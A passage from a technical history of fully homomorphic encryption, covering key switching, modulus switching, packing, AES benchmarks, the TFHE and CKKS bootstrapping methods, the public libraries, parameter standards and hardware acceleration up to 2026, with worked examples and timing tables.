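Adding two LWE ciphertexts is easy, since the server just adds them number by number. Multiplication is awkward. The product of the two decryption formulas,

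(b₁ − ⟨a₁, s⟩)(b₂ − ⟨a₂, s⟩),

does have the right parity, because it equals the product of the two noises. The server can expand the brackets without knowing s. But the result contains terms in every product sᵢsⱼ, so its coefficients form a much longer ciphertext. With n = 1,000 unknowns, a ciphertext of 1,001 numbers grows to 501,501, and multiplying two of those would give about 126 billion.

Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan solved this in 2011 with a step they called relinearisation. The owner picks a second secret key t and publishes encryptions of all the products sᵢsⱼ under it. Each encryption in effect provides a known linear expression in t that equals sᵢsⱼ, apart from a small even error. The server substitutes these expressions into the long formula. The result is linear in t, so it is an ordinary short ciphertext under the new key, and the even errors do not change its parity.

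Substituting the published encryptions directly would ruin the ciphertext, because a coefficient of the long formula can be almost as large as q and would multiply the encryption's error by that much. The owner therefore also publishes encryptions of 2sᵢsⱼ, 4sᵢsⱼ, 8sᵢsⱼ and so on. The server writes each coefficient in binary and adds up the encryptions that match its 1s. For a 30-bit modulus, each coefficient then contributes at most 30 small errors.

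The same procedure can move a ciphertext from any key to any other, and cryptographers now call the general version key switching. An owner who uses a fresh key after each multiplication never has to publish an encryption of a key under itself.

Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan based all this on plain LWE and no longer needed squashing or the sparse subset sum assumption, but they still needed bootstrapping to go beyond a modest depth. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping* (2012), Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan gave an optimistic estimate that the work per gate was still at least about λ⁴. Their paper removed the limit on depth without bootstrapping.

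### Modulus switching

The new route uses a second technique from 2011, modulus switching. The server takes a ciphertext modulo q, multiplies every number in it by p/q for some smaller modulus p, and rounds each result to the nearest whole number with the same parity as the original. This gives a valid ciphertext modulo p for the same message and key, with the noise scaled down by a factor of nearly p/q.

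An example with one unknown shows how this works. Let q = 10,001, let the secret be s = 3, and let the ciphertext be a = 4,321 and b = 3,263. Then b − 3a is 301 modulo q, which is odd, so the message is 1. To switch to p = 101, the server scales a to 43.64 and b to 32.95 and rounds them to the odd numbers 43 and 33. Decryption gives 33 − 129 = −96, which is 5 modulo 101. The message is still 1, and the noise has dropped from 301 to 5 without the server seeing the key.

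Scaling alone would have reduced 301 to about 3, and rounding added the other 2. The rounding error is multiplied by the secret, so the method needs a secret made of small numbers. Brakerski and colleagues proved in general that the new noise is below (p/q) times the old noise plus the sum of the sizes of the numbers in the secret. (For ring-LWE the second term has some further factors.)

The noise fell 60-fold but the modulus fell 99-fold, so the noise now takes up a larger share of the available room than before. Brakerski and colleagues raised this themselves as a reason to doubt that the step helps, and answered that the absolute size of the noise also matters because multiplication squares it. Squaring multiplies noise of 301 by 301, but noise of 5 by only 5.

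If fresh ciphertexts have noise 1,000, four levels of multiplication without modulus switching raise the noise to 10⁶, 10¹², 10²⁴ and then 10⁴⁸. With switching, the server divides the modulus by 1,000 after each level, which brings the noise back down from 10⁶ to about 1,000. The table shows the number of levels before decryption fails, ignoring rounding errors.

| Starting modulus | Levels without switching | Levels with switching |
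|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 3 | 8 |
| 10³⁰⁰ | 6 | 98 |
| 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 9 | 998 |

With a ladder of shrinking moduli, the modulus grows by only a fixed number of digits per level, whereas the key in Gentry's whole-number scheme doubled in length with each level. Making the modulus ten times as long therefore allows roughly ten times as many levels, where previously it added only three. This made it possible to write down parameters for a levelled scheme that could handle a circuit of depth 50 or 100.

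Deeper circuits still required more work per gate. They need a longer modulus, so the server has to do arithmetic on longer numbers, and the scheme needs more unknowns to stay secure. For a circuit of depth L and security parameter λ, Brakerski and colleagues put the work per gate at about λL³ under ring-LWE and λ³L⁵ under plain LWE, ignoring logarithmic factors. At λ = 128 and L = 10, these formulas give 128,000 and 210 billion. This gap is why nearly everyone who wanted speed chose ring-LWE.

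For very deep circuits, the paper reintroduced bootstrapping "as an optimization". Decryption in the new scheme has a depth of only about log λ, so a fairly short ladder of moduli is enough to refresh a ciphertext. The work per gate is then about λ², however deep the circuit. *Bootstrapping for HElib* (Halevi and Shoup, 2020) described bootstrapping as still the only known way to keep a scheme's parameters independent of the function it computes.

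### Packing

These figures are all for ciphertexts that hold one value each, but Smart and Vercauteren noticed that the polynomials in such schemes can each hold many.

In a small example, plaintexts have the form m₀ + m₁x, with coefficients modulo 5 and the rule x² = −1. Modulo 5, both 2 and 3 are square roots of −1, since 4 and 9 each leave a remainder of 4. Substituting x = 2 or x = 3 into any such polynomial is therefore consistent with the rule, and the two results serve as separate slots. The polynomial 3x holds the values 1 and 4, and 4 + 4x holds 2 and 1. Their product is 12x + 12x², which reduces to 3 + 2x. That polynomial holds 2 and 4, which are 1 × 2 and 4 × 1, so the server has multiplied two pairs of numbers with one multiplication.

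With longer polynomials and a suitable prime, the number of slots can equal the number of coefficients, so a ciphertext may hold hundreds or thousands of values. Smart and Vercauteren's method depends on the ring structure, but Brakerski, Gentry and Halevi later pointed out in *Packed Ciphertexts in LWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* that schemes based on plain LWE can also pack values, using a different method.

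Packing suits a job such as multiplying each of 4,096 loans by its own interest rate. Packing alone doesn't help add the results together, because each operation combines only values in matching slots. The server could unpack the slots into separate ciphertexts, but this loses most of the efficiency gained by packing.

The solution is to move the values between slots within the ciphertext. In the example, replacing x by x³ swaps the two values. It turns 3x, which holds 1 and 4, into 3x³ = −3x = 2x, which holds 4 and 1. Making the substitution in a ciphertext also changes the key that decrypts it, so the server then uses key switching to restore the original key. With more slots, suitable substitutions rotate all the values by a chosen number of places. To total 4,096 values, the server rotates them by 2,048 places and adds the result to the original. It then repeats this on each new sum,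 rotating by 1,024 places, then 512, and so on down to 1. After twelve rotations, every slot holds the total.

### Overhead that hardly grows with security

A general program needs more than rotations because it may have to move any value to any position. In 2012, Gentry, Halevi and Smart showed in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead* how to evaluate such a program without unpacking the values.

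They borrowed a design from telephone exchanges, the Beneš network, which can put any number of items in any order by passing them through rows of switches. Each switch swaps two items or leaves them in place. Within a row, the two items at each switch are always the same distance apart, so the server can carry out the whole row with two rotations. It then multiplies by lists of 0s and 1s to select the moved or unmoved value for each slot. For 4,096 slots, 23 rows are enough for any rearrangement.

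Programs also reuse values, and rearranging values doesn't copy them. To make copies, the server duplicates all the ciphertexts, blanks out the surplus copies, and merges ciphertexts that have become less than half full. Each round doubles the number of copies, so a value that feeds a thousand gates takes ten rounds.

They used these tools to prove that the server can evaluate any circuit of t gates in time t · polylog(λ), where polylog(λ) is some fixed power of log λ. The best overhead before 2011 was about λ^3.5. However, the theorem holds only under certain conditions.

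- The circuit must be wide. On average, each layer must contain a number of gates at least proportional to λ. A long calculation in which every step waits for the one before it, such as squaring a single number a thousand times, leaves most slots empty.
- The values must come from a small finite field, one whose size is at most polynomial in λ. Bits qualify, and so do bytes.
- Security rests on ring-LWE.
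- Deep circuits need bootstrapping, which the server can afford after every layer because it refreshes a whole packed ciphertext at a time. Without it, the bound gains another factor of roughly the depth. As in Gentry's construction, removing the limit on depth altogether requires circular security.

Gentry and colleagues compared the encrypted computation with the same circuit run on plaintext, so their overhead excludes any efficiency lost in converting a program to a circuit, such as the time an index saves in a search.

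### AES as a benchmark

Theorems of this kind needed a test on a real program, and AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic, became the usual choice. Gentry, Halevi and Smart published the first encrypted evaluation of AES in *Homomorphic Evaluation of the AES Circuit* (2012). Their program takes data and an AES key, both encrypted under FHE, and produces the AES encryption of the data, also encrypted under FHE.

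FHE ciphertexts are much larger than the data they contain, while AES adds almost nothing to the size. A client could therefore upload its files under AES, along with the AES key encrypted under FHE. The server would then run AES decryption under FHE, which removes the AES layer and leaves the files encrypted under FHE, so the server can compute on them. Brakerski and colleagues had suggested storing data this way to save memory.

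AES also fits the new schemes unusually well. It works on blocks of 16 bytes and treats each byte as an element of a field with 256 members. In its 128-bit version it repeats one round of operations ten times. The only step in a round that is not linear over single bits replaces each byte x by its inverse, which equals x²⁵⁴. That looks like a lot of multiplying, but squaring is nearly free here, because a substitution similar to the one that rotates slots squares every slot and adds hardly any noise. The server can compute

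- x³ as x · x²,
- x¹⁴ as x¹² · x² and x¹⁵ as x¹² · x³, where x¹² is x³ squared twice,
- x²⁵⁴ as x²⁴⁰ · x¹⁴, where x²⁴⁰ is x¹⁵ squared four times.

That is four real multiplications at a depth of 3, so ten rounds have a depth of about 30. Before modulus switching, reaching that depth without bootstrapping was infeasible.

A single block has only 16 bytes, far too few to fill a ciphertext, so the implementations process many blocks together. One 2012 version put whole blocks side by side in a ciphertext. Another spread the 16 bytes of each block over 16 ciphertexts, which avoids rotations within a block but makes the whole run take longer. Both used levelled schemes and ran on a machine with a large memory.

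The same team rebuilt the program on HElib, a software library that had grown out of the original work, and revised its paper in 2015. The new program ran on a small laptop with about 3 gigabytes of memory. *Homomorphic AES evaluation using the modified LTV scheme* (2016), by another group, described a rival implementation that used a scheme without key switching and filled 2,048 slots.

| Implementation | Whole run | Blocks | Time per block |
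|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, whole blocks in a ciphertext | 36 hours | 54 | 40 minutes |
| 2012, bytes spread over 16 ciphertexts | 2.5 days | 720 | 5 minutes |
| 2015 revision, no bootstrapping | 4 minutes | 120 | 2 seconds |
| 2015 revision, with bootstrapping | 18 minutes | 180 | 6 seconds |
| Modified LTV scheme | 29 hours | 2,048 | 51 seconds |

Between 2012 and 2015, the best time per block fell by a factor of 150. The wait for an answer fell even more, from 36 hours to 4 minutes. These gains came from better parameters and better code, without a new theory of encryption. Faster hardware can't explain them, because the tests moved from a big server to a laptop.

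Running AES under FHE was still very slow. A processor core with built-in AES instructions can encrypt a gigabyte per second, or one block every 16 nanoseconds. Compared with that, FHE was slower by an amortised factor of about 19 billion in 2012 and 125 million in 2015. A customer who wants AES would use those instructions, but compared with a plaintext program that doesn't, the slowdown would be perhaps ten times smaller.

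The benchmark also shows how poorly the formulas predict which method is faster. By the exponents alone, bootstrapping should win once L³ exceeds λ, which happens at a depth of about 5 for λ = 128. AES has a depth of about 30, and yet the version without bootstrapping took a third of the time per block. (The other version does have an advantage, in that the server can keep computing on its output.)

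### How large a polylogarithm can be

By 2012, the asymptotic overhead for wide circuits had little room left to fall. It cannot shrink below a constant, and the theorem had already reduced it to a power of log λ. But Gentry and colleagues noted that the polylogarithmic factors in their scheme were "rather large", and that it remained to be seen how much the scheme would improve in practice on the approach Gentry and Halevi had implemented.

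A short calculation shows why the caution was needed. At λ = 128, log₂ λ is 7. The theorem does not specify the power of the logarithm, but several parts of the construction contribute logarithmic factors, including the length of the modulus, the rows of the switching network and the depth of decryption. Suppose that these factors multiply to the fourth power of the logarithm, with no constant in front.

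| Overhead formula | At λ = 128 | At λ = 256 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ^3.5 | 23.7 million | 268 million | 11.3-fold |
| λ | 128 | 256 | 2-fold |
| (log₂ λ)⁴ | 2,401 | 4,096 | 1.7-fold |

A slowdown of 2,401, which is 7 to the fourth power, is polylogarithmic. If the notation also omits a factor of ten in elementary steps per gate, the slowdown is 24,010 and the theorem still holds. With a sixth power instead of a fourth, and the same factor of ten, the slowdown would be over a million.

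The last row is also worse than the one above it at any security level in use. The fourth power of the logarithm drops below λ only when λ passes 65,536, which would mean protection against attacks of 2^65,536 steps. The theorem does guarantee that stronger security adds little overhead, since doubling λ from 128 to 256 raises the overhead by only 70 percent. But users in 2012 already had as much security as they wanted at λ = 128 or less. They needed lower overhead at that level, which required reducing the constant factors.

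## 2013 to 2020: faster bootstrapping, approximate arithmetic and public libraries

In 2014, one bootstrapping operation in HElib took about six minutes. Each run refreshed many packed values, so the time per value was acceptable, but a server that needed to evaluate only one encrypted gate had to wait just as long. A different kind of scheme eventually removed that wait, although its inventors had claimed only that it was faster in theory.

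### Ciphertexts as matrices

In *Homomorphic Encryption from Learning with Errors* (2013), Gentry, Sahai and Waters wanted to multiply ciphertexts without relinearisation. In their scheme, now called GSW, a ciphertext is a square matrix C and the secret key is a vector v. Multiplying v by C gives μv, where μ is the message, so v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns v = (1, 1) into (3, 3), so it encrypts 3. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) turns v into (2, 2), so it encrypts 2. Adding the matrices gives rows (3, 2) and (1, 4), an encryption of 5. Multiplying them gives rows (2, 4) and (1, 5), an encryption of 6.

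Anyone can compute exact eigenvectors, so the real scheme adds a small error, C·v = μ·v + e, and its security rests on LWE. The product of two ciphertexts then satisfies

C₁·C₂·v = μ₁μ₂·v + μ₂·e₁ + C₁·e₂.

Because the messages are bits, the error e₁ is multiplied by at most 1. A step called flattening rewrites the matrices in binary, so every entry is 0 or 1 and e₂ grows by at most a factor of N, the number of columns. If the server keeps a running product on the left and multiplies it by fresh ciphertexts with errors of at most B, each step adds at most N·B to the noise, and 500 multiplications add at most 500·N·B. With modulus switching, the same multiplications would need a sequence of 500 moduli.

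Gentry and colleagues presented GSW as asymptotically faster than earlier schemes based on plain LWE, but cautioned that even a ring-LWE version would be slower than the best ring schemes by logarithmic factors. GSW later proved well suited to bootstrapping. Its noise grows slowly over long chains of multiplications if each one uses a fresh ciphertext, and the encrypted key bits that the server multiplies by are always fresh.

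### Decryption as a table lookup

Ducas and Micciancio, in *FHEW* (2015), tried to speed up the smallest useful computation, one NAND gate followed by one refresh. The gate itself takes almost no computation. Suppose the numbers are modulo 512, and the bits 0 and 1 are encrypted as 0 and 128 plus noise. The server subtracts both ciphertexts from 320. Ignoring noise, this leaves 64 if both bits are 1, and 192 or 320 otherwise. Rounding to the nearer of 0 and 256 turns 64 into 0 and the other two values into 256. This is the NAND of the two bits, with 256 now representing 1.

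The refresh takes nearly all the computation. To decrypt an LWE ciphertext, one computes the phase, b − a₁s₁ − … − aₙsₙ, which is the encoded message plus noise, and rounds it. Rounding is awkward to express as a circuit, so Ducas and Micciancio replaced it with a lookup.

They stored the table in the coefficients of a polynomial, with the rule x^N = −1. Dividing the polynomial by x moves every coefficient down one place, except the constant coefficient, which moves to the top with its sign reversed. To read entry 9, they divided by x⁹ and took the constant coefficient.

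As an illustration, take messages from 0 to 3, phases modulo 32, and a server that wants to compute 3 − m. The table has 16 coefficients:

3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The messages 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the codes 2, 6, 10 and 14. An encryption of 2 with noise −1 has phase 9, and coefficient 9, counting from 0, is 1, which is correct because 3 − 2 = 1. The noise did not change the result because the neighbouring entries hold the same value.

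The server can't compute the phase directly because the phase depends on the secret key. For example, if the ciphertext is a = (5, 20) and b = 14, and the secret bits are 1 and 0, the phase is 14 − 5 = 9.

1. The server divides the table by x¹⁴, which it can do because b is public.
2. It must now multiply the table T by x⁵ if s₁ is 1. Using a GSW encryption of s₁, it computes T + s₁·(x⁵·T − T), which equals x⁵·T if s₁ is 1 and T if s₁ is 0.
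3. It does the same with x²⁰ and s₂.
4. The table has now moved down nine places, though the server can't tell how far. It extracts the constant coefficient, an encryption of 1.

This procedure is called blind rotation. The noise in the result comes from the encrypted key bits and the final conversion back to an ordinary LWE ciphertext, not from the ciphertext being refreshed.

FHEW computed a NAND gate and refreshed the result in 0.69 seconds on one 3 GHz Intel core. The program had about 600 lines of code and used 2.2 gigabytes of memory. Ducas and Micciancio estimated that HElib's amortised time per bit operation was of the same order as FHEW's, so FHEW shortened the wait for a single gate without much improving throughput.

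The formula in step 2 comes from a successor, TFHE, which Ilaria Chillotti, Nicolas Gama, Mariya Georgieva and Malika Izabachène introduced in *Faster fully homomorphic encryption* (2016). They cut bootstrapping time to under 0.1 seconds and shrank the bootstrapping key from 1 gigabyte to 24 megabytes. The full version, *TFHE*, reported bootstrapping in 13 milliseconds on one core of an Intel i7-4910MQ at 2.90 GHz, with a 16-megabyte key.

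Part of the gain came from dropping unnecessary work. FHEW updated a six-row matrix at every step but read the answer from only one row, so TFHE computes just one row. TFHE's key also holds only 500 encrypted key bits, while FHEW's held about 23,000 precomputed encryptions. Both tests seem to have used the same processor, so nearly all of the 53-fold speed-up came from better algorithms. However, according to Micciancio and Polyakov (2021), in *Bootstrapping in FHEW-like Cryptosystems*, TFHE's security rests on somewhat stronger assumptions than the original FHEW's, including a secret key made only of 0s and 1s.

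A timeline by the cryptographer Xianhui Lu in *Is Fully Homomorphic Encryption Ready for Now?* lists the record for refreshing a single gate as 1.8 milliseconds by 2025. That is a million times faster than the half hour that Gentry and Halevi needed in 2010. But the full paper by Chillotti and colleagues describes encrypted bit operations as "about one billion times slower" than plaintext ones.

Timings like these also don't show differences in reliability. FHEW's parameters allowed a wrong result about once in 2³¹ gates. That is fine for a demonstration, but a program of a billion gates could fail up to 37 percent of the time. The French company Zama set a much stricter limit, one failure in 2¹²⁸, and used 4-bit messages. Its first version took 53 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, according to Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*, and a graphics processor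 now does the same in under a millisecond.

### An encrypted 8-bit processor

Since the table can hold any function, the server can compute something useful during the refresh it has to do anyway, a technique called programmable bootstrapping. Its main limit is message size. A polynomial with 1,024 coefficients gives each 4-bit message a run of 64 entries, but each 8-bit message only 4, so noise of 2 or 3 makes the server read the wrong entry. Longer polynomials give each message more entries but take more time to process. Lu reported 0.52 seconds for an 8-bit lookup in 2025.

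The French research institute CEA-List built a virtual processor from such lookups. Its paper *Fast fully-homomorphic encryption* describes about fifty instructions for encrypted 8-bit numbers, enough to program sorting, averaging and a single artificial neuron. On half a dozen test algorithms, the processor was on average almost twice as efficient as earlier work. Lu lists the processor's instruction times next to those of a faster rival that Lu's own group helped build.

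| Instruction on two encrypted bytes | CEA-List | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 185 ms | 227 ms |
| Addition | 345 ms | 227 ms |
| Multiplication | 505 ms | 227 ms |
| Division | 4,801 ms | 227 ms |

At 345 milliseconds each, a million additions take four days.

The rival approach takes the same time for every instruction in the table because it looks up the whole answer, and lookup time doesn't depend on which function the lookup table holds. It relies on circuit bootstrapping, a technique from the TFHE papers that produces GSW ciphertexts. These can control a blind rotation, unlike the LWE ciphertexts that ordinary bootstrapping produces. Ten encrypted bits in this form can select one of 1,024 table entries with ten conditional rotations of 34 microseconds each. Producing one such bit took 137 milliseconds in the TFHE tests and about 14 milliseconds in 2025, so preparing the inputs takes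 far longer than the lookup.

### Noise as rounding error

TFHE is poorly suited to arithmetic on long numbers, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes many gates or many small lookups. The packed schemes multiply easily, but the numbers get longer with each multiplication. If they start with five digits and double in length each time, ten levels of multiplication produce numbers of 5,120 digits. Ordinary programs avoid this by rounding off the last digits after each step, but rounding takes a lot of computation under exact encryption.

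In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song introduced a scheme, now called CKKS after their initials, that can round encrypted numbers with little computation but gives only approximate results. Other schemes keep the message separate from the noise so that decryption can remove the noise completely, whereas CKKS leaves the noise in the last digits of the number and the user accepts it as another rounding error.

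Suppose the user stores 3.14159 and 2.71828 as whole numbers by multiplying them by 100,000, and encryption adds noise of 3 and −2. The ciphertexts then hold 314,162 and 271,826. Their product is 85,397,399,812, which carries the factor of 100,000 twice. The server divides the ciphertext and its modulus by 100,000, much as in modulus switching, leaving an encryption of 853,974. The user decrypts this to 8.53974, while the true product is 8.53972 to five decimal places.

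This step, called rescaling, both shortens the number and removes most of the noise. The loss of precision is modest. When 16 numbers with 20 correct bits each are multiplied together, CKKS guarantees about 15 correct bits in the product, compared with about 16 for ordinary approximate arithmetic. A ciphertext can hold half as many numbers as its polynomials have coefficients, so one whose polynomials have 65,536 coefficients can hold 32,768 numbers.

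### Bootstrapping with a sine wave

Every rescaling uses up part of the modulus, so CKKS in its 2017 form was a levelled scheme. In 2018 its inventors, with Kyoohyung Han, added bootstrapping.

When the modulus q has become too small, the server treats the ciphertext as having a much larger modulus. The numbers in the ciphertext stay the same, but decryption no longer subtracts multiples of q, so it gives m + qI instead of m, where I is an unknown whole number of limited size. To remove qI, the server must compute the remainder after division by q under encryption. The graph of that function is a row of sloping lines with sudden drops between them, and no polynomial of moderate degree follows it closely everywhere.

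A sine wave closely approximates reduction modulo q near multiples of q. The function (q/2π)·sin(2πt/q) repeats every q, so adding qI doesn't change its value, and it is nearly equal to t when t is close to 0. With q = 1,000 and I = 3, a message of 5 becomes 3,005, and the sine returns 4.9992. A message of 50 becomes 3,050, and the sine returns only 49.18. Users therefore have to keep the message small compared with q.

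The server can only add and multiply, so it also has to approximate the sine. The 2018 method used a short Taylor polynomial for a small fraction of the angle, then doubled the angle repeatedly, with one multiplication per doubling. A Fourier transform computed under encryption before the sine step moves the encrypted polynomial's coefficients into the packed slots, and another after it moves them back.

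That version refreshed 128 numbers in 139.8 seconds, about 1.1 seconds per number, and preserved 12 bits of precision (one part in 4,096). Later the same year, Chen, Chillotti and Song (2018) cut the time to about 0.01 seconds per number in *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*. They merged steps of the Fourier transform and replaced the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev approximation, which is more accurate over the whole range of angles.

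Each refresh adds error of its own, which limits precision even though the depth of computation is unlimited. Some computations tolerate this error well. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, moves towards a better solution at every step and so tends to correct small earlier errors. Neural networks also consist largely of weighted sums, and a classifier's answer changes only if an error alters which score is highest. Statistics start from measurements that are already inexact. CKKS is poorly suited to a bank ledger that must balance to the cent or a search for an exact match, because it may return 0.0001 where the program expects 0.

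Functions such as "the larger of x and 0", which is common in neural networks, still need polynomial approximations. Sharing decrypted CKKS results can put the secret key at risk, because those results contain the noise.

### Which family suits which job

Developers now mostly choose among CKKS, TFHE and two exact packed schemes, BGV and BFV. BGV is the 2012 scheme of Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, and BFV is a close relative that keeps the message in the highest digits instead of the lowest. In a 2018 talk, *Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon, Han and colleagues said that the exact packed schemes of the time had slow bootstrapping, while the bitwise schemes had lookup tables but very large ciphertexts. With its original parameters, TFHE uses a 16,032-bit ciphertext to hold one bit.

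Recent CKKS bootstrapping times depend heavily on how many numbers the ciphertext holds. In *PP-STAT* (2025), a system for encrypted statistics, refreshing 32,768 numbers took 43.5 seconds, or 1.3 milliseconds per number. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) reports that the standard method took 3.6 seconds for 1,024 numbers and 1.7 seconds for one on an Apple M2 processor. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) then reduced the time for one number to 4.6 milliseconds on 32 processor threads. On the same machine, Zama's TFHE-rs library took 7.3 milliseconds to refresh a 4-bit message.

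| | BGV and BFV | TFHE | CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact whole numbers modulo a chosen t | Bits and small whole numbers | Approximate real numbers |
| Packing | Up to thousands of values | Usually one value | Up to tens of thousands of values |
| Wait for one bootstrapping | About 6 minutes (HElib, 2014) | 1.8 ms for a gate (2025); 7.3 ms for 4 bits (2026) | 43.5 s for 32,768 numbers (2025); 4.6 ms for one (2026) |
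| Amortised cost | Under 7 ms per value (2023) | Same as the wait | 1.3 ms per number (2025); 0.06 to 0.13 ms in batches of 256 (2026) |
| Best use | Exact sums and counts over many records | Comparisons, decisions, table lookups | Statistics, neural networks |

The entries come from different machines and security settings, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The BGV and BFV column also includes both an old library and a newer method, listed by Lu, that performs a table lookup while refreshing a ciphertext.

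The server can also do more computation on a refreshed CKKS ciphertext than on a refreshed TFHE bit before it has to refresh again. In the *PP-STAT* test, it could multiply 11 times in a row between refreshes. At that depth, each multiplication takes about 0.13 milliseconds per number, including bootstrapping, which accounts for 95 percent of the time.

The AES benchmark shows the trade-off on a single task. In Lu's comparison, the fastest TFHE program encrypts one block in 11.5 seconds. A CKKS program takes 236 seconds but processes about 16,400 blocks at once, or 14.4 milliseconds per block. Lu's slides list this as a 16,666-fold gain in throughput over the program of Gentry, Halevi and Smart, but that figure divides the old program's total time of 240 seconds by the new time per block. The old program took 2 seconds per block, so the gain is 139-fold. This reduces the amortised slowdown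 against built-in AES instructions from 125 million-fold to about 900,000-fold.

The families have begun to overlap. CKKS can now do table lookups on exact bits, and in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) a graphics card refreshed 16,384 of them in 5.24 milliseconds. Servers can also convert ciphertexts between families, for instance to average incomes in CKKS and compare the result with a threshold in TFHE. Köstler and Guimarães argue that waiting time on multi-threaded processors no longer distinguishes CKKS from TFHE, though functionality, key sizes and security assumptions still do.

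### Public libraries

By 2020, programmers could download several free FHE libraries, whereas in 2010 anyone who wanted to try FHE more or less had to write their own implementation.

| Library | Developers | Main schemes |
|---|---|---|
| HElib | IBM | BGV, CKKS |
| SEAL | Microsoft | BFV, CKKS |
| PALISADE | New Jersey Institute of Technology and partners | BGV, BFV, CKKS |
| OpenFHE | PALISADE's developers with authors of HElib, FHEW and the first CKKS library | BGV, BFV, CKKS, FHEW, TFHE |
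| Lattigo | EPFL in Lausanne, later the company Tune Insight | BGV, BFV, CKKS |
| TFHE-rs | Zama | TFHE |

DARPA's programme to speed up FHE paid for much of the early work behind PALISADE, which appeared in 2017. OpenFHE replaced it in 2022. The original TFHE library went from a proof of concept in August 2016 to a first full release in May 2017, according to its project page, *Fast Fully Homomorphic Encryption Library over the Torus*. That page now directs users who want newer features to TFHE-rs. Zama's *TFHE Deep Dive* recommends TFHE-rs to developers who want full control over TFHE without dealing with its low-level code.

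### Safe parameters

A library user still has to choose the number of unknowns, the modulus and the size of the noise. A larger modulus allows more multiplications but needs more unknowns to stay secure. Mistakes are hard to notice, because a program with weak parameters gives correct answers and usually runs faster.

In 2018 researchers from universities and companies published the *Homomorphic Encryption Security Standard*, a white paper that recommends ways to estimate how much computation known attacks require, and parameters that resist those attacks. It gave libraries a common reference for claims such as "128-bit security", though it had no legal force.

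TFHE shows why a standard was needed. Chillotti and colleagues had estimated that their bootstrapping key, with 1,024 unknowns, offered 198 bits of security. When they later recalculated with the attack models that the standard recommends, the estimate was only 129 bits for the same number of unknowns, even with four times as much noise, which should make an attack harder. For another part of the key, they raised the number of unknowns from 500 to 612 to reach 128 bits. Nobody had broken the old parameters, but the security margin was much smaller than they had estimated. The library adopted updated parameters in February 2020.

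Formal standards are taking longer. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a five-part standard, ISO/IEC 28033, covering the main families and conversion between them. Lu expected the first parts in one or two years.

### Choices left to experts

Even with safe parameters, a program's speed depends on which scheme the programmer chooses, how they arrange the data in the ciphertext slots, which polynomials they use to replace non-polynomial functions, and when they bootstrap. In the *PP-STAT* setting, a multiplication takes 0.2 seconds and a bootstrapping takes 43.5 seconds, so one extra multiplication that forces another bootstrapping adds as much time as about 220 multiplications.

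The best choice can also depend on the amount of data. The method introduced in *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* refreshes one number in 0.3 seconds, almost six times faster than the standard method, but it takes 23.6 seconds to refresh 1,024 numbers, more than six times slower than the standard method. Compilers such as HEIR now automate some of these decisions, but every available operation is far slower than its plaintext equivalent.

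## Graphics processors and purpose-built chips, 2021 to 2026

A compiler can reduce the number of encrypted operations in a program, but making each operation faster takes better algorithms or hardware. In March 2020, DARPA announced Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE), a programme to build the hardware. DARPA's *Building Hardware to Enable Continuous Data Protections* (2020) set the goal of a chip that runs FHE at most about ten times slower than unencrypted computation.

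A year later, the agency chose four teams, led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel Federal. The programme's manager, Tom Rondeau, estimated in the announcement (DARPA, 2021) that FHE was about a million times slower than plaintext computing. The teams therefore needed to make it about 100,000 times faster. Intel said its chip could cut processing time by five orders of magnitude, according to a copy of its announcement on TechPowerUp.

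Rondeau also said that a computation that takes a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks under FHE. That doesn't match a millionfold slowdown, which would turn a millisecond into less than 17 minutes. A single week is 605 million milliseconds. DPRIVE's starting point was therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 600, which makes it hard to judge how close anyone has come to the goal.

### What the hardware has to compute

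Most of the recent accelerators run CKKS. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, usually with 65,536 coefficients each, and a coefficient can be about 1,400 bits long. Ordinary processors work on 64 bits at a time. DARPA originally wanted chips that could handle words of 1,024 bits or more directly, but *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds on designs that use short words and a residue number system.

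Such a system replaces a long number with its remainders modulo several small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, the number 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 4 becomes (1, 4, 4). Multiplying the remainders separately for each prime gives (2, 3, 5), the remainders of 17 × 4 = 68. Real systems use dozens of primes, typically below 2³². A polynomial becomes a table with one row for each prime and one column for each coefficient.

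Apart from simple additions and multiplications of table entries, the hardware performs three operations on these tables.

- The number-theoretic transform (NTT) speeds up the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying every coefficient of one by every coefficient of the other takes 4.3 billion multiplications per row. The NTT instead replaces each polynomial with its values at 65,536 special points, much as the small packing example used the values at x = 2 and x = 3. The server can multiply those values one by one. A fast transform takes 524,288 small steps per row.
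- Base conversion works out a number's remainders modulo new primes. To find the remainder of 68 modulo 11 from (2, 3, 5), the hardware needs all three old remainders.
- An automorphism reorders the columns, which rotates the packed values.

According to Kim and colleagues, the NTT accounts for more than half of the arithmetic. Much of it occurs in key switching, which the server must perform after every rotation and every multiplication of two ciphertexts. Xu, Adivarahan and colleagues (2026) note in *FPGA Acceleration of Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Adaptive Key Switching* that key switching can take up 80 percent of the running time. The standard key-switching method has four steps.

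1. Split the rows of the polynomial into a few groups.
2. Convert each group from values back to coefficients, use base conversion to add rows for more primes, and transform the new rows to values again.
3. Multiply each extended group by the matching part of the evaluation key and add up the products.
4. Use base conversion again to remove the extra rows.

Because the NTT needs complete rows and base conversion needs complete columns, the hardware has to go through the whole table repeatedly, both by row and by column. Each pass does only a little arithmetic on each number.

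### Waiting for data

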